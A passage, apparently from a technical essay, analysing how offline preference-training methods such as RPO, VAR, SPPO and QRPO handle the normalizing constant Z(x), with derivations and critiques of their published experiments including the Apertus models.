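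Small samples usually underestimate Z. Ẑ is unbiased, but its average depends on rare responses with exceptionally high rewards, and most small samples contain none. Taking the logarithm adds a downward bias, because the logarithm is concave and the average of log Ẑ is therefore below log Z. With a single sampled response, β log Ẑ equals that response's reward, which averages μ. If that response is also the one being trained on, the target score is r − r = 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

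### Estimating a success rate

Z(x) is much easier to estimate when rewards are 0 or 1, because it then depends on the prompt only through the reference policy's success rate p, as shown earlier. When p is well above exp(−1/β), the relative error in Z is about √((1−p)/(pn)) for n samples, however small β is. For p = 0.1, a hundred samples give an error of 30%, which at β = 0.1 moves V* by only 0.03. When there are fewer than about ten possible reward values, Matrenok and colleagues likewise suggest counting how often each one occurs.

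The estimate of V* can be far too low when none of the sampled responses succeeds. With eight responses and p = 0.1, this happens 43% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. At β = 0.1 the correct value is 0.77, which corresponds to a Z of about 2,200. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) bound the squared error of log Z when it is estimated from n responses. Their bound falls like (1−p)/(pn) when n is above roughly 1/p, but can be as large as 1/β² when n is smaller.

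### Using the responses already in the log

Sampling and scoring new responses for every prompt costs time, so some methods try to estimate Z(x) from the training data alone. Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), the method of Faye and colleagues, uses all the logged responses to the same prompt:

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r_j/β).

This sum omits nearly all the terms of the original sum over all text, so the target probabilities add up to 1 over the logged responses alone, even if the reference policy would almost never write any of them. Differences between the targets for one prompt are still correct, because the error is the same for every response, but training also pushes the model strongly toward imitating the logged responses. If a prompt has only one logged response, its target probability is 1 whatever the reward, so the loss would teach the model to repeat even an answer that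 got a thumbs-down.

Faye and colleagues' test results are hard to reconcile with this formula. With Mistral-7B, GPT-4o preferred RPO to supervised fine-tuning 88.6% of the time. Removing the estimate of V* lowered this to 86.7%, and keeping a quarter of the responses to each prompt lowered it to 85.1%. The dataset, UltraFeedback, has four responses per prompt, so keeping a quarter leaves one, and the printed formula would then ignore the rewards. We'd expect the result to resemble supervised fine-tuning, but GPT-4o still preferred it by a wide margin. The code may compute Ẑ differently from the printed formula.

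Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, estimate Z(x) with only one response per prompt by borrowing responses from the rest of the batch. Their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), minimizes KL(π* ‖ π_θ). This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on responses from the reference policy, with a weight on each response of

exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x).

Errors in Z(x) matter less here than in the squared loss. Replacing Z(x) with any positive number that depends only on the prompt rescales the loss for that whole prompt, and the policy that minimizes it is still π*. A wrong value changes how much each prompt counts, but it doesn't give any response a wrong target.

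For a micro-batch of B records, the estimate is

Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x_i) exp(r(x_i,y_j)/β).

The method pools the responses in a batch and uses them to estimate a separate normalizer for each prompt. A reward model has to score every response against every prompt, including mismatched pairs such as a request for a bread recipe and an answer about Python. A batch of B prompts with one response each therefore needs B² rewards. A thumbs-up log can't supply all of them, because no user rated the mismatched pairs.

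The factor π_ref(y_j|x_i) is a more serious problem. It would belong in the formula if the responses were spread uniformly over all possible text, which Du and colleagues assume for large batches. (Even then, the average would have to be multiplied by the number of possible texts.) In fact the responses come from the reference policy, which already favors likely text. Suppose the log-probability of the bread recipe is −60 after its own prompt, and that of the Python answer after the bread prompt is −120. The recipe's term is then larger by a factor of e^60 before rewards come in, so it makes up practically the whole sum:

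Ẑ(x_i) ≈ (1/B) π_ref(y_i|x_i) exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β).

Dividing by this estimate cancels the reward. The remaining weight, B/π_ref(y_i|x_i), is about 10^27 for a batch of eight and is largest for the least likely responses. No optimizer could use such weights directly, so the implementation presumably rescales them.

Dropping the factor would not fully solve the problem. Suppose β = 1, a good recipe has a reward of 2, a bad one has a reward of 0, and the seven borrowed responses each have a reward of −5 because they are irrelevant. The good recipe then gets a weight of 7.95 and the bad one 7.64, although the good recipe's weight should be 7.4 times as large. Each response appears in its own normalizer, so Ẑ depends on the response as well as the prompt, and the argument that a wrong constant is harmless no longer applies.

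VAR nevertheless did well in its tests. Starting from a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged a reward of 62.1 on prompts testing helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 59.5 for DPO. The gap was smaller when both started from a fine-tuned model, with VAR at 68.3 and DPO at 68.0. Du and colleagues also varied the batch size with Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks covering knowledge, math, coding and reasoning.

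| Responses used to estimate Z(x) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Batch of 2 | 67.49 |
| Batch of 4 | 68.28 |
| Batch of 8 | 68.42 |
| 8 samples from the reference policy for each prompt | 68.32 |

Du and colleagues take the last row as support for the batch estimate, which needs less compute. But we could see the same result if the normalizer hardly matters in this experiment. They trained only on the highest-scoring of four responses to each prompt, so a model trained with equal weight on every record would still have learned from good answers. The main results don't include plain fine-tuning on those same answers, which is the comparison we'd need to tell these explanations apart.

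They also report that the variance of Ẑ drops sharply as the batch grows from 2 to 8, and that at small batch sizes the variance is lower than with fresh samples. Low variance is weak evidence of accuracy here, because an average of terms that are nearly all close to zero varies little.

### A fixed constant

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets V*(x) = ½ for every prompt instead of estimating Z(x). In each round of its method, SPPO, the current model writes several responses to every prompt, and a small preference model compares them. A response's reward is its average chance of beating the others. Training then minimizes a squared loss, with the current model as the reference policy for that round.

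Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that each response beats any other with probability 0 or 1, chosen at random with equal chance. With many opponents, every response then wins half the time, and V* is exactly ½. But no response is then better than another, so the model has no preference to learn.

A better justification is that when a model's responses are compared with each other, they must win half the time on average, so the mean reward is ½ on every prompt. This removes most of the variation in reward level between prompts that makes a shared constant so harmful for thumbs-up data. V* still exceeds the mean by an amount that depends on β. If all comparisons follow one strict ranking, the win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and V* is 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 0.1.

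Wu and colleagues also describe ½ as a baseline, which is reasonable because the responses come from the model at the start of each round. With this constant, SPPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. This result shows that the constant can work with fresh responses, but it provides little evidence about whether it works with old logs.

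### The mean reward of several samples

When rewards aren't designed to have a known average, a method can estimate the average from samples. The training recipe for Moonshot AI's language models Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2 samples several responses to each prompt and uses their mean reward in place of V*(x). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes the same idea under the name Mirror Descent Policy Optimization, in which the current policy becomes the new reference after every round.

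For Gaussian rewards, V* = μ + σ²/(2β), so the mean reward underestimates V* by σ²/(2β). With σ = 1, that is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. For any reward distribution, the shortfall is β KL(π_ref ‖ π*), which DRO's value network has to learn on top of the average reward. The mean is therefore too low unless all rewards are equal, and the error grows with the distance between π_ref and π*.

Xu and colleagues work out which policy this wrong offset produces. With responses from the reference policy, the earlier result for a wrong offset becomes

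r(x,y) − r̄(x) − s(x,y) = d(x) π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

where r̄ is the mean reward and d is a positive number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Xu and colleagues solve this for π using the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·e^w. They also show that the same policy maximizes

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (d/2) χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

The χ² divergence is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. It penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. For 0/1 rewards, d approaches p(1−p) as β goes to zero, so some restraint remains even when the KL penalty has almost vanished.

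The extra penalty shrinks updates mainly on hard prompts. At β = 0.1, solving the equation for a prompt with a 10% success rate gives a new rate of 75%, while the KL-penalized optimum is above 99.9%. For a prompt that starts at 50%, the new rate is 99.7%.

This caution is useful when samples are few. Suppose one of 16 responses to a prompt is correct, and the estimate for each response uses the other 15. At β = 0.1, estimating log Z sets the target probability of every wrong answer to about 1/1,470 of its current value, while using the mean reward sets it to about half. If none of the 16 had been correct, both methods would have left these probabilities unchanged, so the entire reduction depends on one lucky sample.

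Xu and colleagues tested both versions on math problems with 16 responses per prompt, taking 16 update steps on each batch of samples. The version with estimated log Z was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β, while the version with the mean stayed stable. The table gives average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME math competitions. (GSPO is a variant of GRPO designed to be more stable.)

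| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.80 | 32.24 |
| GSPO | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| Mean reward, best β tested | 19.58 | 44.01 |

On the larger model, the method outperforms GRPO but not GSPO, so GRPO was a weak baseline there. The more important result for our question is that a substitute for log Z with a known bias outperformed a noisy estimate of log Z, at least on responses no more than 16 updates old.

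### Subtracting the constant within a group

Several responses to one prompt also make it possible to avoid the constant altogether. If we subtract the group's mean from the scores as well as from the rewards, the residual is

(r_i − r̄) − (s_i − s̄),

and V*(x) cancels. Squaring and summing this residual gives the same pairwise loss that a completely flexible V produces in DRO. The mean-reward method subtracts r̄ but not s̄. At the start of each round s̄ is zero and the two losses have the same gradient up to a constant factor, and they separate as the policy moves.

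These group-based losses need neither a normalizer nor a value network, but they require several rated responses to each prompt, so they no longer fit the single-response setting. The developer can generate more responses to a logged prompt, but the users who rated the original responses won't rate the new ones. A reward model has to rate them instead, and the direct methods were meant to remove the need for one.

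## Changing the reward so that the normalizer is known

Estimating Z(x) from samples fails at small β because the estimate depends on rare, very high rewards, and nobody knows in advance how high those rewards are for a given prompt. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), by Matrenok and colleagues, replaces the reward with one that has the same distribution on every prompt, which reduces Z to a one-line integral. It does this by ranking each response against the reference policy's own responses to the same prompt.

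### From ranks to a known constant

The quantile reward of a response is the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores no higher:

R_q(x,y) = Pr[r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y)], with y′ drawn from π_ref(·|x).

A response that beats 70% of what the reference policy writes has a quantile reward of 0.7, whether the prompt is easy or hard.

Suppose the original rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen. How likely is a response from the reference policy to have a quantile reward of at most α? Its reward has to fall in the lowest share α of the reference policy's rewards, and the probability of that is α. The quantile reward is therefore uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Since Z is the reference policy's average of exp(reward/β),

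Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

Neither the prompt nor the language model appears in this formula. The QRPO loss is the squared loss from before with the new reward and its exact constant:

(R_q(x,y) − β log[β(exp(1/β) − 1)] − s(x,y))².

In their code, Matrenok and colleagues drop the −1, which simplifies the formula to V* = 1 + β log β. This makes no practical difference at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the default in DRO, the simplified formula gives 1 instead of the correct 0.54, so the full formula is needed.

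Adding h(x) to every reward on a prompt also leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so their ranks and the targets stay the same. For example, if a reward model overrates everything written about companionship, QRPO is unaffected as long as the same model scores the reference responses.

Before training, the developer samples n responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scores them, along with the response to be trained on. The estimated quantile reward is the fraction of the n reference scores that are at or below the training response's score. Training is then ordinary gradient descent on the loss, with no further sampling and no second network.

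### One response at β = 0.1

A response that ranks above 7 of 10 reference responses has a quantile reward of 0.7. Subtracting the constant, 0.77, gives a target score of −0.07. Dividing by β gives a target log-ratio of −0.70, so training should make the response about half as likely as it was. The table gives the targets for other ranks.

| Reference responses beaten, out of 10 | Target score | Factor on the reference probability |
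|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.77 | 1/2,200 |
| 5 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| 7 | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 1.35 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 10 |

An above-average response can become less likely because the optimal policy at this β concentrates on the best responses, and their extra probability has to come from other responses. Scores start at zero, so the first update raises a response's probability only if its quantile reward exceeds 0.77, which is true of the top 23% of the reference policy's responses. This share is roughly β log(1/β). Matrenok and colleagues put it at 5% for β = 0.01 and 1% for β = 0.001.

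They checked this on a preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average quantile reward of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely. A common complaint about DPO is that it lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and shifts it to text outside the data. QRPO also does this at a small β, but its decrease follows from an explicit target.

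### The policy that ranks produce

Replacing the reward changes which policy is optimal. Matrenok and colleagues compare the new optimum to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The quantile t of the kept response has density N t^(N−1). If the reward is log t instead of t, the optimal policy multiplies reference probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(log t/β) = t^(1/β), which is exactly best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1.

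At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for QRPO without the logarithm is close to best-of-11. Its average quantile is 0.90, compared with 0.92 for best-of-11, and the KL divergence from the QRPO policy to best-of-11 is 0.035 nats.

The logarithm is one case of a general option. A developer can apply any function f to the quantile reward and still compute the normalizer, because

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt

is a single number for all prompts, provided it is finite. If the integral has no closed form, a computer can evaluate it once per value of β. Two entries from the paper's table are:

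| Transformation f(t) | Z | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| log t | β/(β + 1) | Best-of-N policy |
| Inverse of the standard normal distribution function | exp(1/(2β²)) | Gaussian rewards |

The second entry gives V* = 1/(2β), the same constant as for the Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1 in the previous section. Estimating it there took an impossible number of samples, but here it is known from the formula. The reward itself is still hard to estimate. A response that beats all ten reference responses has an estimated quantile of 1, which the inverse normal function maps to infinity. A response that beats nine gets 1.28, far below the threshold of 5 at β = 0.1. With the logarithm, a response that beats none gets a reward of negative infinity.

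Matrenok and colleagues prove that, for small β, all increasing smooth functions f with a finite value and a nonzero slope at t = 1 lead to nearly the same optimal policy once β is rescaled by that slope. This is because only the highest ranks matter when β is small, and these functions are nearly straight lines close to t = 1. The choice of f can still affect training, and in preliminary experiments log t did slightly worse than t.

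Using ranks discards information about how much better one response is than another. If the reference policy's answers to one prompt range from terrible to excellent and its answers to another are nearly equal in quality, QRPO sets the same targets for both. At β = 0.1, its optimal policy has a KL divergence of 1.3 nats from the reference policy on every prompt, including prompts where the ranking mostly reflects noise in the reward model. With the original rewards, the optimal policy would barely differ from the reference policy on those prompts.

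Ranks also lose information once the model has improved well beyond the reference policy, because nearly everything it writes then beats all the reference responses. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds, with the latest model as the new reference. They show that N rounds at β reach the same optimum as one round at β/N. Their derivation assumes a fixed reward, but QRPO's reward changes if the developer ranks responses against the new reference. With re-ranking, two rounds of best-of-11 at β = 0.1 amount to best-of-121, whereas one round at β = 0.05 gives only best-of-21. Re-ranking would therefore move the model away from the original much faster than the β/N rule suggests.

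### Noise in the ranks

QRPO has no noise in the normalizer, but it has to estimate each response's quantile from a finite sample of n reference responses. If the true quantile is q, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)/n). With q = 0.7 and ten reference responses, that is 0.14. At β = 0.1, this produces an error of about 1.4 in the target log-ratio, or a factor of four in the target probability. Training should make this response less likely, but 38% of the time the response will score higher than at least eight of the ten reference responses, and training will initially make it more likely.

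This is still far better than estimating Z for Gaussian rewards at the same β. The estimated quantile of a new response is also correct on average, so errors can cancel across many similar prompts, whereas estimates of Z from small samples are systematically too low.

Training on the reference responses themselves, which the paper recommends to save computation, introduces a small bias. The formula as printed counts each response among those that score no higher than itself. With ten responses, the estimated quantiles therefore run from 0.1 to 1.0, and three of the ten exceed the threshold at β = 0.1 instead of the expected 2.3. With only one response, the quantile is always 1 and provides no information.

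The number of reference responses needed depends on the source of the training responses. Matrenok and colleagues varied this number, n, from 1 to 20 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air, a dataset of synthetic prompts with answers from a stronger Llama model. Performance rose steadily with n when they trained on the reference policy's own responses, but one to three reference responses were enough when they trained on the stronger model's answers. The stronger model's answers usually rank near the top, where q(1−q) is small and the estimate is therefore precise.

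At β = 0.1, training on the reference policy's own responses worked better than training on the dataset's answers, even with relatively few reference responses. At β = 0.003, training on the dataset's answers worked better and gave the best performance overall.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

The derivation assumes that ties are rare, and with yes/no labels nearly every comparison can be a tie. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good. No response scores higher than a good one, so its quantile reward is 1. A bad response ties with all the other bad ones, so its quantile reward is 1 − p, and the normalizer is

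Z(x) = p exp(1/β) + (1 − p) exp((1 − p)/β).

Z depends on the prompt again. The next table shows what happens at β = 0.1 if a developer still uses 0.77, the constant for uniform rewards.

| | Easy prompt (p = 0.9) | Hard prompt (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile reward, bad response | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correct constant | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Correct factor, good response | 1.11 | 2.32 |
| Correct factor, bad response | 0.0001 | 0.85 |
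| Factor with 0.77, good response | 10 | 10 |
| Factor with 0.77, bad response | 0.001 | 3.68 |

On the hard prompt, training would make responses with a thumbs-down almost four times as likely, because a quantile reward of 0.9 is above the threshold.

Even with the correct constant, the quantile reward is a poor choice here. Good and bad responses to the hard prompt differ in reward by only 0.1, so the optimal policy raises the success rate from 10% to 23%. With ordinary rewards of 0 and 1 and the same β, the success rate would be above 99.9%. Matrenok and colleagues leave experiments with yes/no rewards to future work. Since a developer has to estimate p anyway, it seems simpler to keep the original rewards and use the formula for Z from the previous section.

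A more basic problem is that QRPO, like the group-based losses, needs ratings for new responses, which a log of human labels alone doesn't contain. The developer could train a reward model on the log and use its continuous scores for both the logged and the new responses, which would largely avoid ties. But then the logged labels would affect the language model only through the reward model.

### The experiments on chat

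Matrenok and colleagues presented QRPO at NeurIPS 2025. They compared it with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the usual score with a log-probability divided by the response's length. The chat experiments used Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, with Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback as training data. For each pairing of model and dataset, they tried nine settings of β and the learning rate on six versions of the data. Each version used the dataset's responses or one of two kinds of newly sampled pairs, with or without extra fine-tuning on the preferred answers. This produced 216 models per method, and a coding task added nine more, for a total of 225.

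For each method, the table reports the model that performed best on a validation set. The scores are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
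| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

With Llama, QRPO clearly beats DPO and more narrowly beats SimPO. With Mistral, it is roughly tied with both. The three have the same win rate on UltraFeedback, and on Magpie-Air, QRPO leads SimPO by 0.4 points with length control but trails it by about 3 without. The paper's error bars come from sampling the finished models repeatedly. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger than the error bars show.

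They also report that QRPO and REBEL show less length bias than DPO and SimPO, meaning a weaker correlation between a response's length and its score under the trained model. They attribute this to the reward model, which was trained to resist length bias, and say that converting its rewards into preferences loses this protection. But the Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before length control and 49.8% after it, which suggests that its answers were much longer than GPT-4 Turbo's.

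These results are weak evidence that an exact normalizer matters. On Magpie-Air, the best QRPO models used β = 0.0003 and a single reference response, so every quantile reward was 0 or 1 and the constant was 0.998. At the start of training, a response that beat its reference response had a residual of 0.002, and one that lost had a residual of −0.998. Early training therefore consisted almost entirely of lowering the probability of losing responses, and setting the constant to 1 would have produced nearly the same initial updates. The paper includes no run with a deliberately wrong constant, which would have tested whether exactness matters.

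Matrenok and colleagues call this low-β regime aggressive. It relies on the network to generalize toward better answers than those training suppresses, and in their runs the models improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply. They advise against it for models that must handle many kinds of task, and suggest several rounds at a larger β instead.

### The experiment on code

The coding task used LeetCode problems, and the reward was the share of tests a solution passed. The researchers sampled 20 solutions per problem and used them as both training data and reference responses.

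| Training | Average tests passed |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 18.8% ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO was measured on just over a hundred test problems. On the validation set, which is just as small, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%, so the two methods may be equally good here.

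Matrenok and colleagues treat the pass rate as continuous, but the starting average is 21%, so many solutions probably pass no tests. If all 20 solutions to a problem pass none, each has a quantile reward of 1. With β = 0.01, the value used for the best QRPO model, the target is to make every failed solution a hundred times as likely. Dropping such problems would avoid this, as it did for the impossible prompts discussed earlier.

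### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares QRPO with another method for single-response data. Matrenok and colleagues left out KTO because of its different objective and DRO because of its second network. They also cite the SimPO paper, which had found KTO weaker than DPO and SimPO on similar benchmarks. These reasons are understandable for a paper about alternatives to DPO, but the experiments don't show whether a known constant works better than a learned one.

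The training data weren't single-response either. To give every method the same number of responses and training steps, the researchers kept the pairs and applied the QRPO loss to each response separately. This probably matters less than it did for DRO, because QRPO doesn't need a second response to learn the prompt constant.

### QRPO in the Apertus models

*Apertus* (2025), a technical report on open Swiss language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes a larger application of QRPO, with ten reference responses per prompt. A reward model scored responses on ordinary topics. On controversial topics, a language model rated from 1 to 9 how well each response followed a charter based on Swiss constitutional values. The team averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the language model gave each, which makes ties less likely.

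In the Apertus team's comparisons, QRPO and DPO performed similarly on the 8B model, and QRPO did better on the 70B model. These results extend the evidence to a much larger model, but they aren't an independent replication, since QRPO's developers work at EPFL, one of the institutions behind Apertus.

The Apertus version divides β by the response's length, both in the score and in the constant. With the team's β of 5, a 100-token response has an effective β of 0.05 and becomes more likely if it ranks in the top 15%, while a 500-token response has an effective β of 0.01 and must rank in the top 5%. The target probabilities still add up to 1 if rank is unrelated to length. If longer responses tend to rank higher, the total generally differs from 1 and the constant is no longer exact. The team still found that dividing by length consistently improved both QRPO and DPO.

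In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) replace QRPO with DPO for the next generation of Apertus models, then apply a separate method for the charter to the 8B model. They use an online version of DPO for both sizes, in which the current model writes 8 or 12 responses to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the best and worst form a pair. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the fine-tuned 8B model scored 80.2 before DPO, 86.1 after online DPO, and 80.0 after DPO on a fixed dataset.

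The switch illustrates that a developer who can sample and score responses doesn't need QRPO to deal with the normalizer. They can form pairs instead, and the normalizer then cancels without any change to the reward. For them, QRPO is worth using only if it makes better use of the scores than a pairwise method does. We can't conclude from the switch that QRPO's loss was worse, because the source of the responses also changed.

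*Reward Alignment Optimization*, by Li, Leng and colleagues, proposes another offline pointwise method. It uses an explicit reward model to set exact target probabilities for responses, and relates their normalization terms through a principle called "prefix consistency". Like QRPO, it needs a reward model in addition to the log.
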